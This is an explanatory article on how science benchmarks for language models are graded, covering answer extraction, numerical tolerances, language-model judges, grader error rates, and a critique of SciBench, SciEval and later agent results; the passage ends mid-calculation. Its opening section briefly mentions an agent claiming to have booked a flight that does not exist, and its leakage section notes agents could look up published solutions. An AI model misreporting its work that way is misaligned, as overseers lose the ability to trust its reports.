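# Grading AI on Science: Benchmarks, Answer Matching and the Reliability of Language-Model Judges

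## How an automatically graded science benchmark works

A science benchmark is a fixed set of questions in physics, chemistry, biology or a related field, together with the answers that its makers count as correct. Researchers put the questions to a language model, a program trained to produce text, and report the percentage it gets right. Two well-known examples from 2023 are SciBench, which draws on university textbooks, and SciEval, which covers physics, chemistry and biology. A benchmark can hold thousands of questions, and researchers may run dozens of models on it several times each, so software usually marks the responses. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls this an automated evaluation, meaning that nobody directly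 judges whether each answer is correct.

Each stored answer is called a reference answer, and together they form the answer key. A grader is any procedure, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. A published score therefore depends on both the system being tested and the grader, and an error by either affects the score.

The system under test may be a model that reads a question and writes one response. It may also be an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter, search or files, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes an agent's transcript (the full record of its outputs and tool calls) from the outcome (the state in which it left its environment). For example, an agent may write that it has booked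 a flight when there is no reservation in the database. In science, an agent may report one fitted value and save another to its results file, so the grader's designer has to choose which to mark.

### One question, from prompt to score

Suppose a benchmark question asks how long a satellite takes to orbit the Earth once at 7,000 kilometres from the planet's centre. Kepler's third law gives T = 2π√(r³/GM), where r is the orbital radius, G the gravitational constant and M the mass of the Earth. The answer key lists 5,829 seconds.

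The evaluator first puts each question in a prompt, with instructions on how to format the answer. There is no standard wording. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* lists four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, and each uses a different prompt. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could have produced on so few questions. The US standards institute NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practice in this area is "only beginning to emerge".

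The model then responds or fails to respond. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned empty responses, cut responses off early or refused requests because of traffic limits. If the evaluator scores these as failures, the model loses points for its host's faults. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, counts wrong answers, responses with no readable answer and crashed requests separately, but treats all three as incorrect when calculating accuracy. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and runs the loop. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

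The next step is to extract the final answer from the response. The response to the satellite question may run to a page and end with "about 97.1 minutes, or 5.83 × 10^3 s". Programs usually find the answer with a regular expression, a pattern to search for in text, such as whatever follows the words "the answer is". A cruder rule takes the last number in the response, which here is the exponent 3. Number formats that vary by country can also cause errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a widely available extraction function that treats every full stop as a decimal point. German uses a full stop to separate thousands, so a German response would give an orbital period of 5,829 seconds as "5.829", and the function would read it as slightly less than six.

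In 2024, *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues) reported that one model scored 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on the same school mathematics problems under three evaluation frameworks. The extraction patterns in the best framework it tested found the right final answer only 74.38% of the time. Models have since become much better at following layout instructions. *ABCD* (2026) found that about 98% of outputs from most models had the requested form on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. But a formula or a quantity with a unit can be written in many more ways than a choice from given options. Evaluators also differ in what they do when they can't find an answer. *ABCD* substitutes a random choice, which will sometimes be right, whereas *More Accurate or More Efficient?* marks the item wrong.

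The grader then compares the extracted answer with the reference and returns a verdict, usually correct or incorrect. The score is the average of the verdicts over all items. A model may answer the same question differently on each attempt, so the score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts passes all of three attempts about 42% of the time and at least one of three about 98% of the time. Any of these percentages could be reported as the score, though they measure different things. The score is also less precise when there are fewer questions. With 198 items and a score near 77%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about three percentage points.

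### Why scientific answers are hard to compare

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difficulty of grading. Let A be the set of all correct responses to a question, and R the model's response. The grader must decide whether R belongs to A, but the answer key usually contains only one member of A, which may be infinite.

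Multiple choice removes the problem by reducing A to one option, but models can sometimes pick that option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. Multiple-choice scores are therefore a doubtful measure of whether a model can produce answers, which is a good reason to ask for free responses even though they are harder to grade.

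A numerical answer can differ slightly from the reference even when the physics is right. A student who takes G as 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ and the Earth's mass as 6.0 × 10²⁴ kilograms gets 5,817 seconds for the satellite, 0.2% below the reference. Graders allow for this with a relative tolerance, the largest error they permit as a fraction of the reference value. The student's answer passes at a tolerance of 1% but fails at 10⁻⁵. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses the stricter value, which is sensible because it checks single calculation steps whose inputs are already fixed.

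When answers have units, the grader also has to recognize that 97.1 minutes and 5,829 seconds agree after rounding, and that a joule is a kg·m²/s². *Neuro-symbolic PRM* uses a software library for this. Checking dimensions alone can't distinguish torque from energy, because they have the same dimensions. Some quantities also need a direction, as in "20 m upwards", which McGinness (2025) gives as a typical answer in *Overview of AI Grading of Physics Olympiad Exams*. Teachers often take off a mark when the unit is missing, but *CoSineVerifier* (2025), a grader for computational science questions, is instructed to accept the bare number.

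A correct formula can be written in an unlimited number of ways. McGinness gives the example of Kepler's law, where √(4π²r³/GM), 2π√(r³/GM) and r²√(4π²/GMr) all express the same period. Computer algebra programs can often establish that two expressions are equal, but no algorithm can do so in every case once expressions include trigonometric functions and exponentiation.

Chemical names cause the same problem. Paracetamol, acetaminophen and N-(4-hydroxyphenyl)acetamide are one compound, and ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as lines of text. A grader that compares spellings will therefore reject some correct answers. If it compares molecular formulas instead, it will accept dimethyl ether when the answer is ethanol, because both are C₂H₆O.

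Prose answers are the hardest to grade automatically. If the correct answer is that an enzyme stopped working because heat unfolded it, "denaturation" is probably a full answer and "the temperature was too high" is perhaps half of one, though two chemists might disagree about the second.

### Rules, judges and trained verifiers

A rule-based grader applies fixed rules, such as string clean-up, a numerical tolerance or computer algebra. It is fast and cheap, and it returns the same verdict every time, but it can reject a correct answer in a form the programmer did not foresee. Anthropic reports an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents try to reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results involved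 chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because several changes were made together, the 53-point increase cannot be attributed to rounding alone.

A judge is a language model used as a grader. It can recognise a paraphrase or an unexpected notation without a rule for it, but it costs more and may give different verdicts on the same answer. A trained verifier is a judge that its developers have fine-tuned (trained further) only to compare an answer with a reference answer. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model, xFinder, to locate the final answer and then match it to the allowed options. Its smallest version extracted the answer correctly 93.42% of the time, compared with 74.38% for the best set of patterns.

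Judges and verifiers still need written rules, which settle many borderline cases. The rules in *SCI-Verifier* (2025), a verifier for science answers, are that the reference is always correct, that errors in the reasoning do not count, and that every part of a multi-part answer must match. Under such rules, a response with three of four values right gets no credit.

Many evaluators now combine the methods. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark on following scientific instructions, uses rules to check numbers, expressions and units where possible, and a judge when a rule does not apply or cannot read the output. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a similar order for search questions, in which an answer that exactly matches the key is accepted and only the others go to the judge. This saves money and catches correct answers in unexpected wording. However, it corrects errors in only one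 direction, since the judge never checks a wrong answer that happened to pass the exact match.

### Three tasks called "LLM-as-a-judge"

The term LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model) covers three different tasks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described them early on, and a recent survey, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), lists the same three.

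In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. This suits chat assistants, where the aim is to find out which reply people prefer. It cannot by itself yield a percentage correct, because the judge can pick a winner even when both answers are wrong. In grading without a reference, the judge sees one response and rates it from its own knowledge. In reference-based grading, the judge also sees the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes reference-based grading as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate answer and v the judge's verdict. This method suits most science benchmarks, since their makers have already written the reference answers.

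A judge that is given a reference answer only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing, rather than, in effect, solve the problem itself. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on MATH, a set of competition problems, using Scott's π, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. On science and general-knowledge questions, more than 80% of the errors that leading models made without a reference were cases where they accepted answers that human graders had marked wrong.

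Zheng and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction in a very small test in 2023. GPT-4 judged a wrong mathematics answer correct in 14 of 20 comparisons with its default instructions, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. The comparisons were pairwise, so the tasks can overlap.

The advantage has limits. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer, though that answer could be worded in different ways. When several answers are correct but the key lists only one, a judge that relies on the key will tend to mark the others down. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) documents this problem for short factual questions. Direct checking is also sometimes easier. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, a program can look for the loop, while comparing the network with a reference network is a much harder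 computation and may reject a correct answer.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader can err in two directions. A false acceptance is a wrong answer marked correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer marked wrong. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which 120 are in fact correct, and the grader sorts them like this:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
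| Correct answers | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts (108/120, or 0.90). Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects (72/80, or 0.90). Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct (108/116, or 0.93). The reported score is the share of all answers that the grader accepts (116/200, or 58%). The true score is 60%.

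The grader got 20 of 200 verdicts wrong, but its reported score is off by only two points because the 12 false rejections and 8 false acceptances mostly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the accuracy of the model being tested. With sensitivity and specificity still at 0.90, the grader reports 26% for a weak model that is right 20% of the time, because there are now many wrong answers it can mistakenly accept. It reports 82% for a strong model that is right 90% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the general pattern in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. An imperfect judge tends to overestimate weak models and underestimate strong ones, and its two error rates determine the accuracy at which overestimates give way to underestimates. In this example that accuracy is 50%, and a true gap of 70 points between the two models shrinks to 56.

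Precision is less stable. For the weak model, the same grader would accept 36 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, so its precision would fall from 0.93 to 0.69 even though its behaviour has not changed. Precision measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on another where models do much better or worse.

The grader's sensitivity and specificity can also differ between models on the same benchmark. Suppose a second model also answers 120 of the 200 questions correctly but writes in a style that is easier to grade. Sensitivity for that model might be 0.95. With specificity unchanged, the grader would accept 114 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, for a score of 61%. The second model would score three percentage points higher than the first, even though both gave the same number of correct answers.

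None of these rates can be calculated from an ordinary run, which gives only the judge's 116 acceptances. To estimate them, people have to mark a sample of the answers the judge marked, called a calibration set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking a representative sample this way whenever a language model does the grading, and Lee and colleagues give formulas for correcting the score with the results.

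## How SciBench and SciEval are built and scored

SciBench and SciEval came out a month apart in the summer of 2023, and neither uses a language model to grade answers. SciBench includes only problems whose answer is a single number, which avoids most of the hard comparisons between a model's answer and the correct one. SciEval relies mainly on multiple choice. Researchers have since run agents on both benchmarks, so these design decisions still affect published scores.

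### SciBench: one number per problem

For *SCIBENCH*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected 869 problems from ten widely used college textbooks: three in physics, four in chemistry and three in mathematics. Seven people used text-recognition software to extract the problems from PDFs, then checked the results by hand. Of these problems, 177 come with a figure. One of the problems without a figure is to calculate how close Halley's comet comes to the Sun, given its orbit's eccentricity (0.967) and period (76 years). The answer is 8.8 × 10¹⁰ metres.

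Wang and colleagues mostly chose free-response problems, so that a model could not guess from a list of options. They kept only problems whose answer is a single number, so that a program could mark them without ambiguity. If a textbook problem had several parts, they either kept only the first part or turned each part into its own problem. SciBench therefore tests models on problems that end in a calculation and leaves out those that ask for a derivation, sketch or explanation.

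The answer key holds each answer as a decimal rounded to three places, so √2/π becomes 0.450. A separate field holds the unit and any power of ten. For the comet, the number would be 8.8 and the unit 10¹⁰ m. Wang and colleagues separated out the powers of ten to avoid numbers too large or too small for the computer to handle. Their standard prompt says that the problem will specify the unit and that the answer should not include it. The model puts its number in a LaTeX box, a program extracts it, and people look for any answers the program missed. An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference. The next section examines the effects of this choice.

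The question supplies the unit, so the model doesn't have to choose one, and a unit of 10¹⁰ m also shows roughly how large the answer is. But if the model gives a correct answer in metres, as 8.8 × 10¹⁰, a program that compares this number with 8.8 will mark it wrong because it is ten billion times too large.

The 103 exam problems come from seven midterm and final exams in data mining, machine learning and differential equations. Wang and colleagues kept them closed to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. Some are multiple-choice or true-false questions. Wang and colleagues graded the solutions with the instructors' rubrics, which assign points to each problem and allow partial credit. GPT-4 averaged 51.57% across the seven exams when prompted to reason step by step. It scored 64.44% on the data mining midterm, where students averaged 80.18%, and 42.67% on the final, where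 they averaged 72.71%.

### The 2023 results, with and without Python

Wang and colleagues tested seven models on the textbook problems under four conditions. The model received the question alone, the question with an instruction to think step by step, a few solved problems from the same textbook, or solved problems that included Python code. In the last condition, the model also had to answer in code. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for four of the models, all long since superseded.

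| Model | Question alone | Step by step | Solved examples | Examples and Python |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 33.79 | 28.52 | 30.36 | 43.22 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.99 | 42.37 | 39.45 | 28.47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9.59 | 12.17 | 11.99 | 19.91 |
| Claude 2 | 14.94 | 13.89 | 15.26 | 14.92 |

The best score, 43.22%, covers only some of the 869 problems. The percentages for the individual textbooks fit 252 correct answers out of 583. Wang and colleagues tested the problems with figures separately, and GPT-4 got 13.8% of those right using captions and extracted text. Most of the other missing problems are probably the ones with worked solutions, which supplied the examples.

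Using Python raised GPT-4's score by 13 points and lowered GPT-4-Turbo's by 11. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer model may have become worse at understanding programs. The scores can't establish this, because the Python condition changed the instructions as well as the tool. The standard prompt specifies three decimal places and no unit, but the Python prompt omits both instructions. A program that printed the full value, including the power of ten, could therefore be marked wrong even if its calculation was correct, although the solved examples may have made the expected format clear.

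The Python condition also differs greatly from a real agent. The model writes its code once, and the evaluators run it and take the output as the answer. The model never sees that output, so it can't notice an impossible result or fix a misspelt variable. A further test with Wolfram Language suggests how much this matters. Claude 2 scored 6.70 points lower with Wolfram than with step-by-step reasoning, and 46.9% of the errors in that setting came from failing to turn a solution into working code. Many broke simple rules, such as by using the reserved letter E as a variable name. An agent would have received the error message and could have tried again.

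Wang and colleagues also studied why models failed. Two students who knew the problems well noted where GPT-3.5's solutions went wrong. The team, with GPT-4's help, used 112 of these notes to draw up a list of ten skills, including calculation, causal reasoning and spatial perception. GPT-3.5 then compared each wrong solution with the correct one and labeled the missing skill. People who reviewed the labels discarded about 20% of them. In a sample of 151, they judged 123 to be right.

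According to these labels, step-by-step prompting cut the share of calculation errors from 29.0% to 13.6% but raised the share of causal reasoning errors from 18.3% to 32.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a prompt can improve one skill and harm another. This is doubtful because the labels are unreliable and each wrong solution gets only one. If a model fixes its arithmetic but the solution is still wrong for another reason, the solution moves to another category, even though the second mistake may have been there all along.

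### SciEval: three parts and several metrics

*SciEval* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports about 18,000 questions across its three sciences, though the counts in the paper add up to more than 19,000. The questions are divided into three parts: static questions, which stay the same; dynamic questions, which software regenerates; and experimental questions, which ask about laboratory work.

| Part | Content | Metric | GPT-4, answering directly |
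|---|---|---|---:|
| Static | About 16,500 questions in all three sciences | Accuracy | 73.93% |
| Dynamic chemistry | 2,000 questions about molecules | Exact match | 11.05% |
| | | BLEU, for text answers | 23.78 |
| | | Mean squared error, for numbers | 891.09 |
| Dynamic physics | 890 calculations with four options | Accuracy | 25.84% |
| Experimental | Open questions on 12 experiments | Manual grading | 93.31 |

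Most of the static questions come from Socratic, a website where people ask and answer study questions. Since the original answers were hard to mark, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten them and write three wrong options for each, then checked the output by hand. They added questions from existing collections, including medical exams and yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. The multiple-choice format makes grading trivial, but a model may get some answers from the options alone, as Chandak and colleagues found. GPT-4 also came first on the test, which is awkward because it wrote some of the wrong options.

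The experimental part covers twelve experiments from university laboratory courses, and Sun and colleagues marked the responses themselves. They observed that the top models were good at explaining principles and designing experiments but unsatisfactory at analysing the results. GPT-4's high overall score of 93.31 does not show this difference.

The chemistry metrics have more serious problems. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words, usually up to four words long, a translation shares with a reference translation. A translation that shares most of its phrases with a good one is probably close in meaning, but changing a single character in a chemical string can change the molecule. If the reference is CC(=O)O, which is acetic acid in SMILES notation, and each character counts as a word, then CC(=O)N scores 0.81 out of 1 even though it is a different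 compound, acetamide. The string OC(C)=O is acetic acid written in another order, but it scores zero because it shares no run of three characters with the reference. SciEval's exact match would correctly reject acetamide, but it would also reject the second spelling of acetic acid unless the grader first converted both strings to a standard form.

Sun and colleagues score numerical answers by mean squared error. A footnote adds that a response with no number gets a squared error of 10¹⁰. Averaged over 2,000 questions, one such response would add 5 million to the mean, or more if only some of the questions have numerical answers. Yet the largest value in the results table is 428,419, for a small model called Alpaca-7B. Either all thirteen models always gave a number, which is hard to believe of small models from 2023, or the published means do not include the penalty as described.

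Even without the penalty, squaring means that a few very bad answers can outweigh all the rest. One molecular weight that is off by 1,000 adds at least 500 to the mean. The entire mean squared error of Galactica-30B, a model that Meta trained on scientific text, was 485.99, the lowest of any model, which Sun and colleagues took as a sign of strong scientific aptitude. But Galactica-30B matched the answer key exactly on 0.9% of the chemistry questions, compared with 11.05% for GPT-4. The two metrics rank the models in opposite orders, and the mean squared error may largely reflect which model avoided a few wild guesses.

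### What the dynamic physics questions measured

The dynamic physics questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. GPT-4 scored 25.84% when it had to answer directly, 17.98% when it reasoned step by step, and 51.01% when it first saw three examples. GPT-3.5 scored 21.80%, 47.19% and 25.39% in the same three conditions. GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning and much better with examples, which suggests that the scores don't simply measure knowledge of physics.

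In the direct condition, the model is told to answer with only a letter. Models of that period then had to do the whole calculation without writing out any steps, so a score near 25% is consistent with a model that can recall the formula but can't do the arithmetic this way.

GPT-4's step-by-step score is stranger, at seven points below the 25% expected from guessing. With 890 questions, luck would rarely move a guesser more than three points from 25%. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 often used wrong formulas. That could explain the score if the formulas led to one of the wrong options, or to a value that matched none of the four, so that GPT-4 gave no letter. A problem with extracting the answers could also have lowered the score. LLaMa-13B's results suggest that format mattered for some models. It scored 7.08% directly and 22.70% with examples, and a model that always picks one of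 the four letters should not score as low as 7%.

Sun and colleagues interpret the 51.01% score as evidence that GPT-4 can learn from three examples. GPT-4 may have learned the formula from them, or only how to lay out the answer. Scripts generate the questions from a set of physics formulas, so an example may have used the same formula as the test question. The three scores are better evidence of how prompting affects GPT-4's performance than of how much physics it knew.

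### Agents on the two benchmarks

Later papers have given SciBench problems to agents with far more freedom than the Python condition allowed. Most use only the chemistry problems.

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ChemAgent*, built an agent that splits a problem into smaller tasks and looks up similar ones in a library of solved tasks. Using gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 57.16% at a relative tolerance of 1%. Their Python baseline of 43.57% comes from the SciBench paper, which used the original GPT-4 and a tolerance of 5%. The stricter tolerance puts ChemAgent at a disadvantage, while the newer model may help it, so the gap between the two scores does not measure the library's contribution alone.

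*ChemToolAgent* (2024) describes an agent with a Python interpreter and a large set of chemistry tools. Over three runs on 223 problems, the tools raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 60.7% to 65.9%, which the paper credits largely to the model's frequent use of Python. GPT-4o's score fell from 60.7% to 60.1%. The appendix on these runs doesn't state a tolerance for numerical answers. A revised version of the paper also compares the agent with ChemAgent, using the same model and the same version of the dataset, and reports 60.7% for ChemToolAgent and 57.2% for ChemAgent. But the first score is an average over problems and the second is an average over textbooks, one of which has about three times as many problems as another. Averaging both over problems raises ChemAgent's score to about 58.3% and reduces ChemToolAgent's lead from 3.5 points to 2.4.

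By 2026 the full benchmark had become too easy for some purposes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* that the chat version of GPT-5.2 solved 437 of 580 problems, or 75.2%, without tools or examples. To leave room for improvement, they made a harder set of 107 problems, partly from GPT-5.2's failures. Their agent, EmbodiedAct, controls the engineering software MATLAB and can monitor a simulation while it runs. It scored highest with Claude Opus 4.5, at 60.75%. The same model scored 56.07% without tools, a difference of five problems, and 44.86% as an ordinary coding agent. That drop resembles GPT-4-Turbo's in 2023, but this coding agent saw its output and had up to five turns, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation.

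Zhang and colleagues had experts sort GPT-5.2's errors. In 35.7% of cases, the answer differed from the reference by more than a factor of 100, which they attribute to the model mishandling units and exponents. They give the example of an answer of 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ where the key has 2.6. But the same mismatch occurs when a model writes a correct answer in full and SciBench's key puts the power of ten in the unit field, so some of these errors may be grading mistakes.

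Another of their cases, about a ball thrown upwards at 20 m/s, adds to the doubt. The ball returns after 2 × 20/9.8, or about 4.1 seconds. GPT-5.2 answered 4.04, but the answer key gives 0.68, and the experts blamed the model for using lunar gravity. The model's answer is within about 1% of the correct one for the problem as the paper words it. The experts also found questions that lack necessary information. One asks the reader to include air resistance "in the previous problem", which the model never sees. This is a predictable result of taking single problems from a textbook.

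The highest scores are in *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for writing out an agent's workflow step by step. On 213 chemistry problems, GPT-5 scored 85.92% with a single prompt, 87.79% as an agent that interpreted the workflow itself, and 90.61% when the software enforced each step. The highest and lowest scores differ by ten problems. The paper describes the grading as "exact match" and states no tolerance. A literal exact match would reject 2.11 when the key has 2.10, so with scores this high the comparison probably allowed some rounding.

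| Source | Problems | Model | No tools | Best agent | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| *ChemToolAgent* | 223, chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 65.9% | Not given |
| Tang and colleagues | 229, chemistry | GPT-4 | 19.48% | 57.16% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 580, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 75.2% | – | Probably 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 107, harder subset | Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.07% | 60.75% | Probably 5% |
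| *AgentSPEX* | 213, chemistry | GPT-5 | 85.92% | 90.61% | "Exact match" |

Zhang and colleagues' category for near misses starts at an error of 5%, which suggests that they counted answers with smaller errors as correct.

Because of these differences, the scores can't be put in a single ranking, and most can't be compared directly with the original 43.22%. The fairest comparison over time is between models that received only the question. GPT-4-Turbo solved 40.99% of 583 problems in the original study, and GPT-5.2 solved 75.2% of 580, apparently at the same tolerance. This large improvement came without agents. The gains from adding an agent are smaller in the recent papers, and in some cases the agent lowered the score.

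Researchers have also used SciEval's static questions to test systems of several cooperating models. *Improving Physics Reasoning in Large Language Models Using Mixture of Refinement Agents* (2024) uses 164 of the physics questions and scores them by accuracy, as the original paper did. SciEval's physics validation set is about that size, but Sun and colleagues reported results on the much larger test set, so the two papers' scores may come from different questions.

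### Leaked problems and regenerated questions

A high score means less if the model has already seen the answers. Language models train on huge collections of text, which can include the benchmark itself, a problem called leakage or contamination. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent it by choosing problems that were not easily available online as text and extracting them from PDFs by hand. That was a reasonable precaution for models trained before the summer of 2023. But they then published the textbook problems and answers online for others to use, and anyone training a later model could have collected them. We therefore can't tell how much of a 90% score in 2026 comes from calculation and how much from memory.

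Agents can also look things up during the test. The software behind *AgentSPEX* offers more than 50 tools, including web search and a browser. If an agent can use them on a textbook problem, it may find the published solution, and a grader that checks only the final number can't distinguish this from solving the problem.

A tool can also leak test answers if it was trained on them. On a different chemistry benchmark, *ChemToolAgent* trained its own prediction tools only on the training questions. It could not inspect the training data of two IBM tools, so it compared the agent's results with those of a similar model that earlier researchers had trained without the test questions. The results were about the same, so any leakage was probably small.

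The design of an experiment can even leak information from the answer key. In one test on a single textbook, Tang and colleagues had ChemAgent go through the problems repeatedly and add only its correct solutions to the library. They barred the agent from using its earlier solution to the same problem, but the solutions it could use for other problems had still been selected with the answer key, which a scientist working on an unsolved question would not have.

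SciEval's dynamic questions address leakage more directly. For physics, Sun and colleagues wrote scripts based on formulas, which can produce new questions each time they run. For the satellite question from the previous section, a script could pick a new orbital radius, say 8,000 kilometres instead of 7,000, and calculate the new reference answer, 7,121 seconds. A model that had memorised the old answer, 5,829, would now be wrong unless it could apply Kepler's law. For chemistry, Sun and colleagues built questions from the properties of molecules in PubChem, a public database.

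The plan for SciEval was to update the questions regularly while also keeping a stable version, because models that answer different questions are harder to compare. But the stable version can leak like any other fixed test. The chemistry questions are less protected than the physics ones, because even when the molecules are new, the facts about them come from a public database that models may have trained on. The physics questions get new numbers but remain the same kind of problem. A model that has seen many questions from the same script can learn its pattern, which helps on the benchmark but perhaps not on a physics problem in an unfamiliar form.

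SciEval's own results are not a reliable measure of leakage. When answering directly, GPT-4 scored 65.22% on static physics and 25.84% on dynamic physics. The gap could mean that it had memorised the static questions, but the two sets also come from different sources, and the dynamic questions are all calculations, while nearly a third of the static ones test other abilities. A proper test would give a model the same questions twice, once with the original numbers and once with new ones, and compare the scores.

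## Deciding whether a number is close enough

Relative tolerances range from 5% in SciBench, through 1% in ChemAgent, to one part in a million, the default in some grading software. A good tolerance accepts answers that differ from the key only because of rounding and rejects answers that differ because of a mistake, but for some problems no single value does both.

### Absolute, relative and combined rules

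The grader compares the model's answer x with the reference answer r. Under an absolute tolerance, it accepts x if |x − r| ≤ a, where a is a fixed amount in the units of the answer. Under a relative tolerance, it accepts x if |x − r| ≤ b|r|, where b is a fraction such as 0.05.

An absolute tolerance only suits a benchmark whose answers are all about the same size. If the tolerance a is 0.01, a model has to get the 5,829 seconds of the satellite question right to six figures, but for a concentration of 0.002 moles per litre the grader accepts anything from zero to 0.012. The rule fails for very small numbers. In *QCBench*, a set of 350 chemistry calculations, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answered 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴ when the key had 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷. The answer is about a thousand times too large, but it differs from the key by far less than 0.01, so the grader would accept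 it.

A relative tolerance handles that case correctly but fails near zero. If r is zero, the tolerance b|r| is also zero, so only an answer of exactly zero passes. A program that calculates sin π in ordinary computer arithmetic gets about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which the grader would mark wrong.

Values slightly above zero also cause trouble when the answer comes from a measurement or a simulation. *Intervention anchors and scientific verification in synthetic vascular predictive representations* (2026) tests this with simulated measurements whose random error has a standard deviation σ of 0.0001. The chance of rejecting a valid measurement is 2[1 − Φ(τ/σ)], where τ is the tolerance and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With a 5% relative tolerance, this chance is practically zero for a true value of 1, 62% for 0.001 and 96% for 0.0001.

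The usual remedy is a combined rule, which accepts an answer x if |x − r| ≤ max(a, b|r|), where r is the reference answer, a the absolute tolerance and b the relative tolerance. The relative tolerance applies when |r| is large, and the absolute tolerance when it is small. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that manage mobile networks, gets the same effect by dividing the error by |r| or a small constant, whichever is larger.

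When a is 5σ, the combined rule in the simulation almost never rejects a valid measurement, but it also accepts nearly everything when the true value is small. At a true value of 0.0001, a faulty measurement with the wrong sign passes 99.9% of the time. That may be reasonable in this case, because the measurement is too noisy to determine the sign. Accepting nearly everything is harder to defend when a is only a software default. NumPy, a widely used Python library, has a comparison function that adds the two tolerances and sets a to 10⁻⁸ by default. If the key is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, a grader built on that function will accept zero, or an answer a million times too large.

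### What each tolerance assumes about rounding

Rounding a number to two significant figures can change it by up to 5%, as when 1.05 becomes 1.0. Rounding to three figures changes it by at most 0.5%. A correct answer rounded to two figures therefore falls within SciBench's 5% tolerance. A 1% tolerance is wide enough for both the key and the response to be rounded to three figures. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ works only if both numbers carry about seven figures, which few textbook answers do, or if both were rounded in the same way.

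Xie and colleagues' grader has a strict mode and a more flexible one. The strict mode has a default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The flexible mode, which they used for their main results, also accounts for the number of decimal places in the answer and the key. The 5% rule is still in use too. *SleuthBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find patterns hidden in tables of data, applies it to numerical values.

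Rounding an answer key to a fixed number of decimal places instead of significant figures can introduce an error larger than the grader's tolerance. Under the three-decimal rule that Wang and colleagues used for SciBench, an answer of 0.0044 would become 0.004 unless they had first moved the power of ten into the unit field. The grader would then reject the unrounded answer because it differs from the key by 10%.

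Scientists also use significant figures to show how precisely they know a value, so writing 2.10 metres implies more precision than writing 2.1 metres. A program that converts both to numbers treats them as equal, so a tolerance rule can't take off a mark for the wrong number of significant figures, as a chemistry teacher might.

### A problem that magnifies small differences

One of SciBench's physical chemistry problems shows how much can depend on rounding. It concerns a black body, an idealised object whose glow depends only on its temperature. The model has to compare the energy output at 450 nanometres (blue light) with that at 700 nanometres (red light) at 298 kelvin, roughly room temperature. Planck's law gives the ratio as

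(λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1),

where λ₁ is the blue wavelength, λ₂ the red one, T the temperature, h Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. The first factor is 9.108. The two exponents are 68.97 for red and 107.29 for blue, so large that subtracting 1 makes no difference. The ratio is therefore 9.108 × e^(−38.32), or 2.08 × 10⁻¹⁶.

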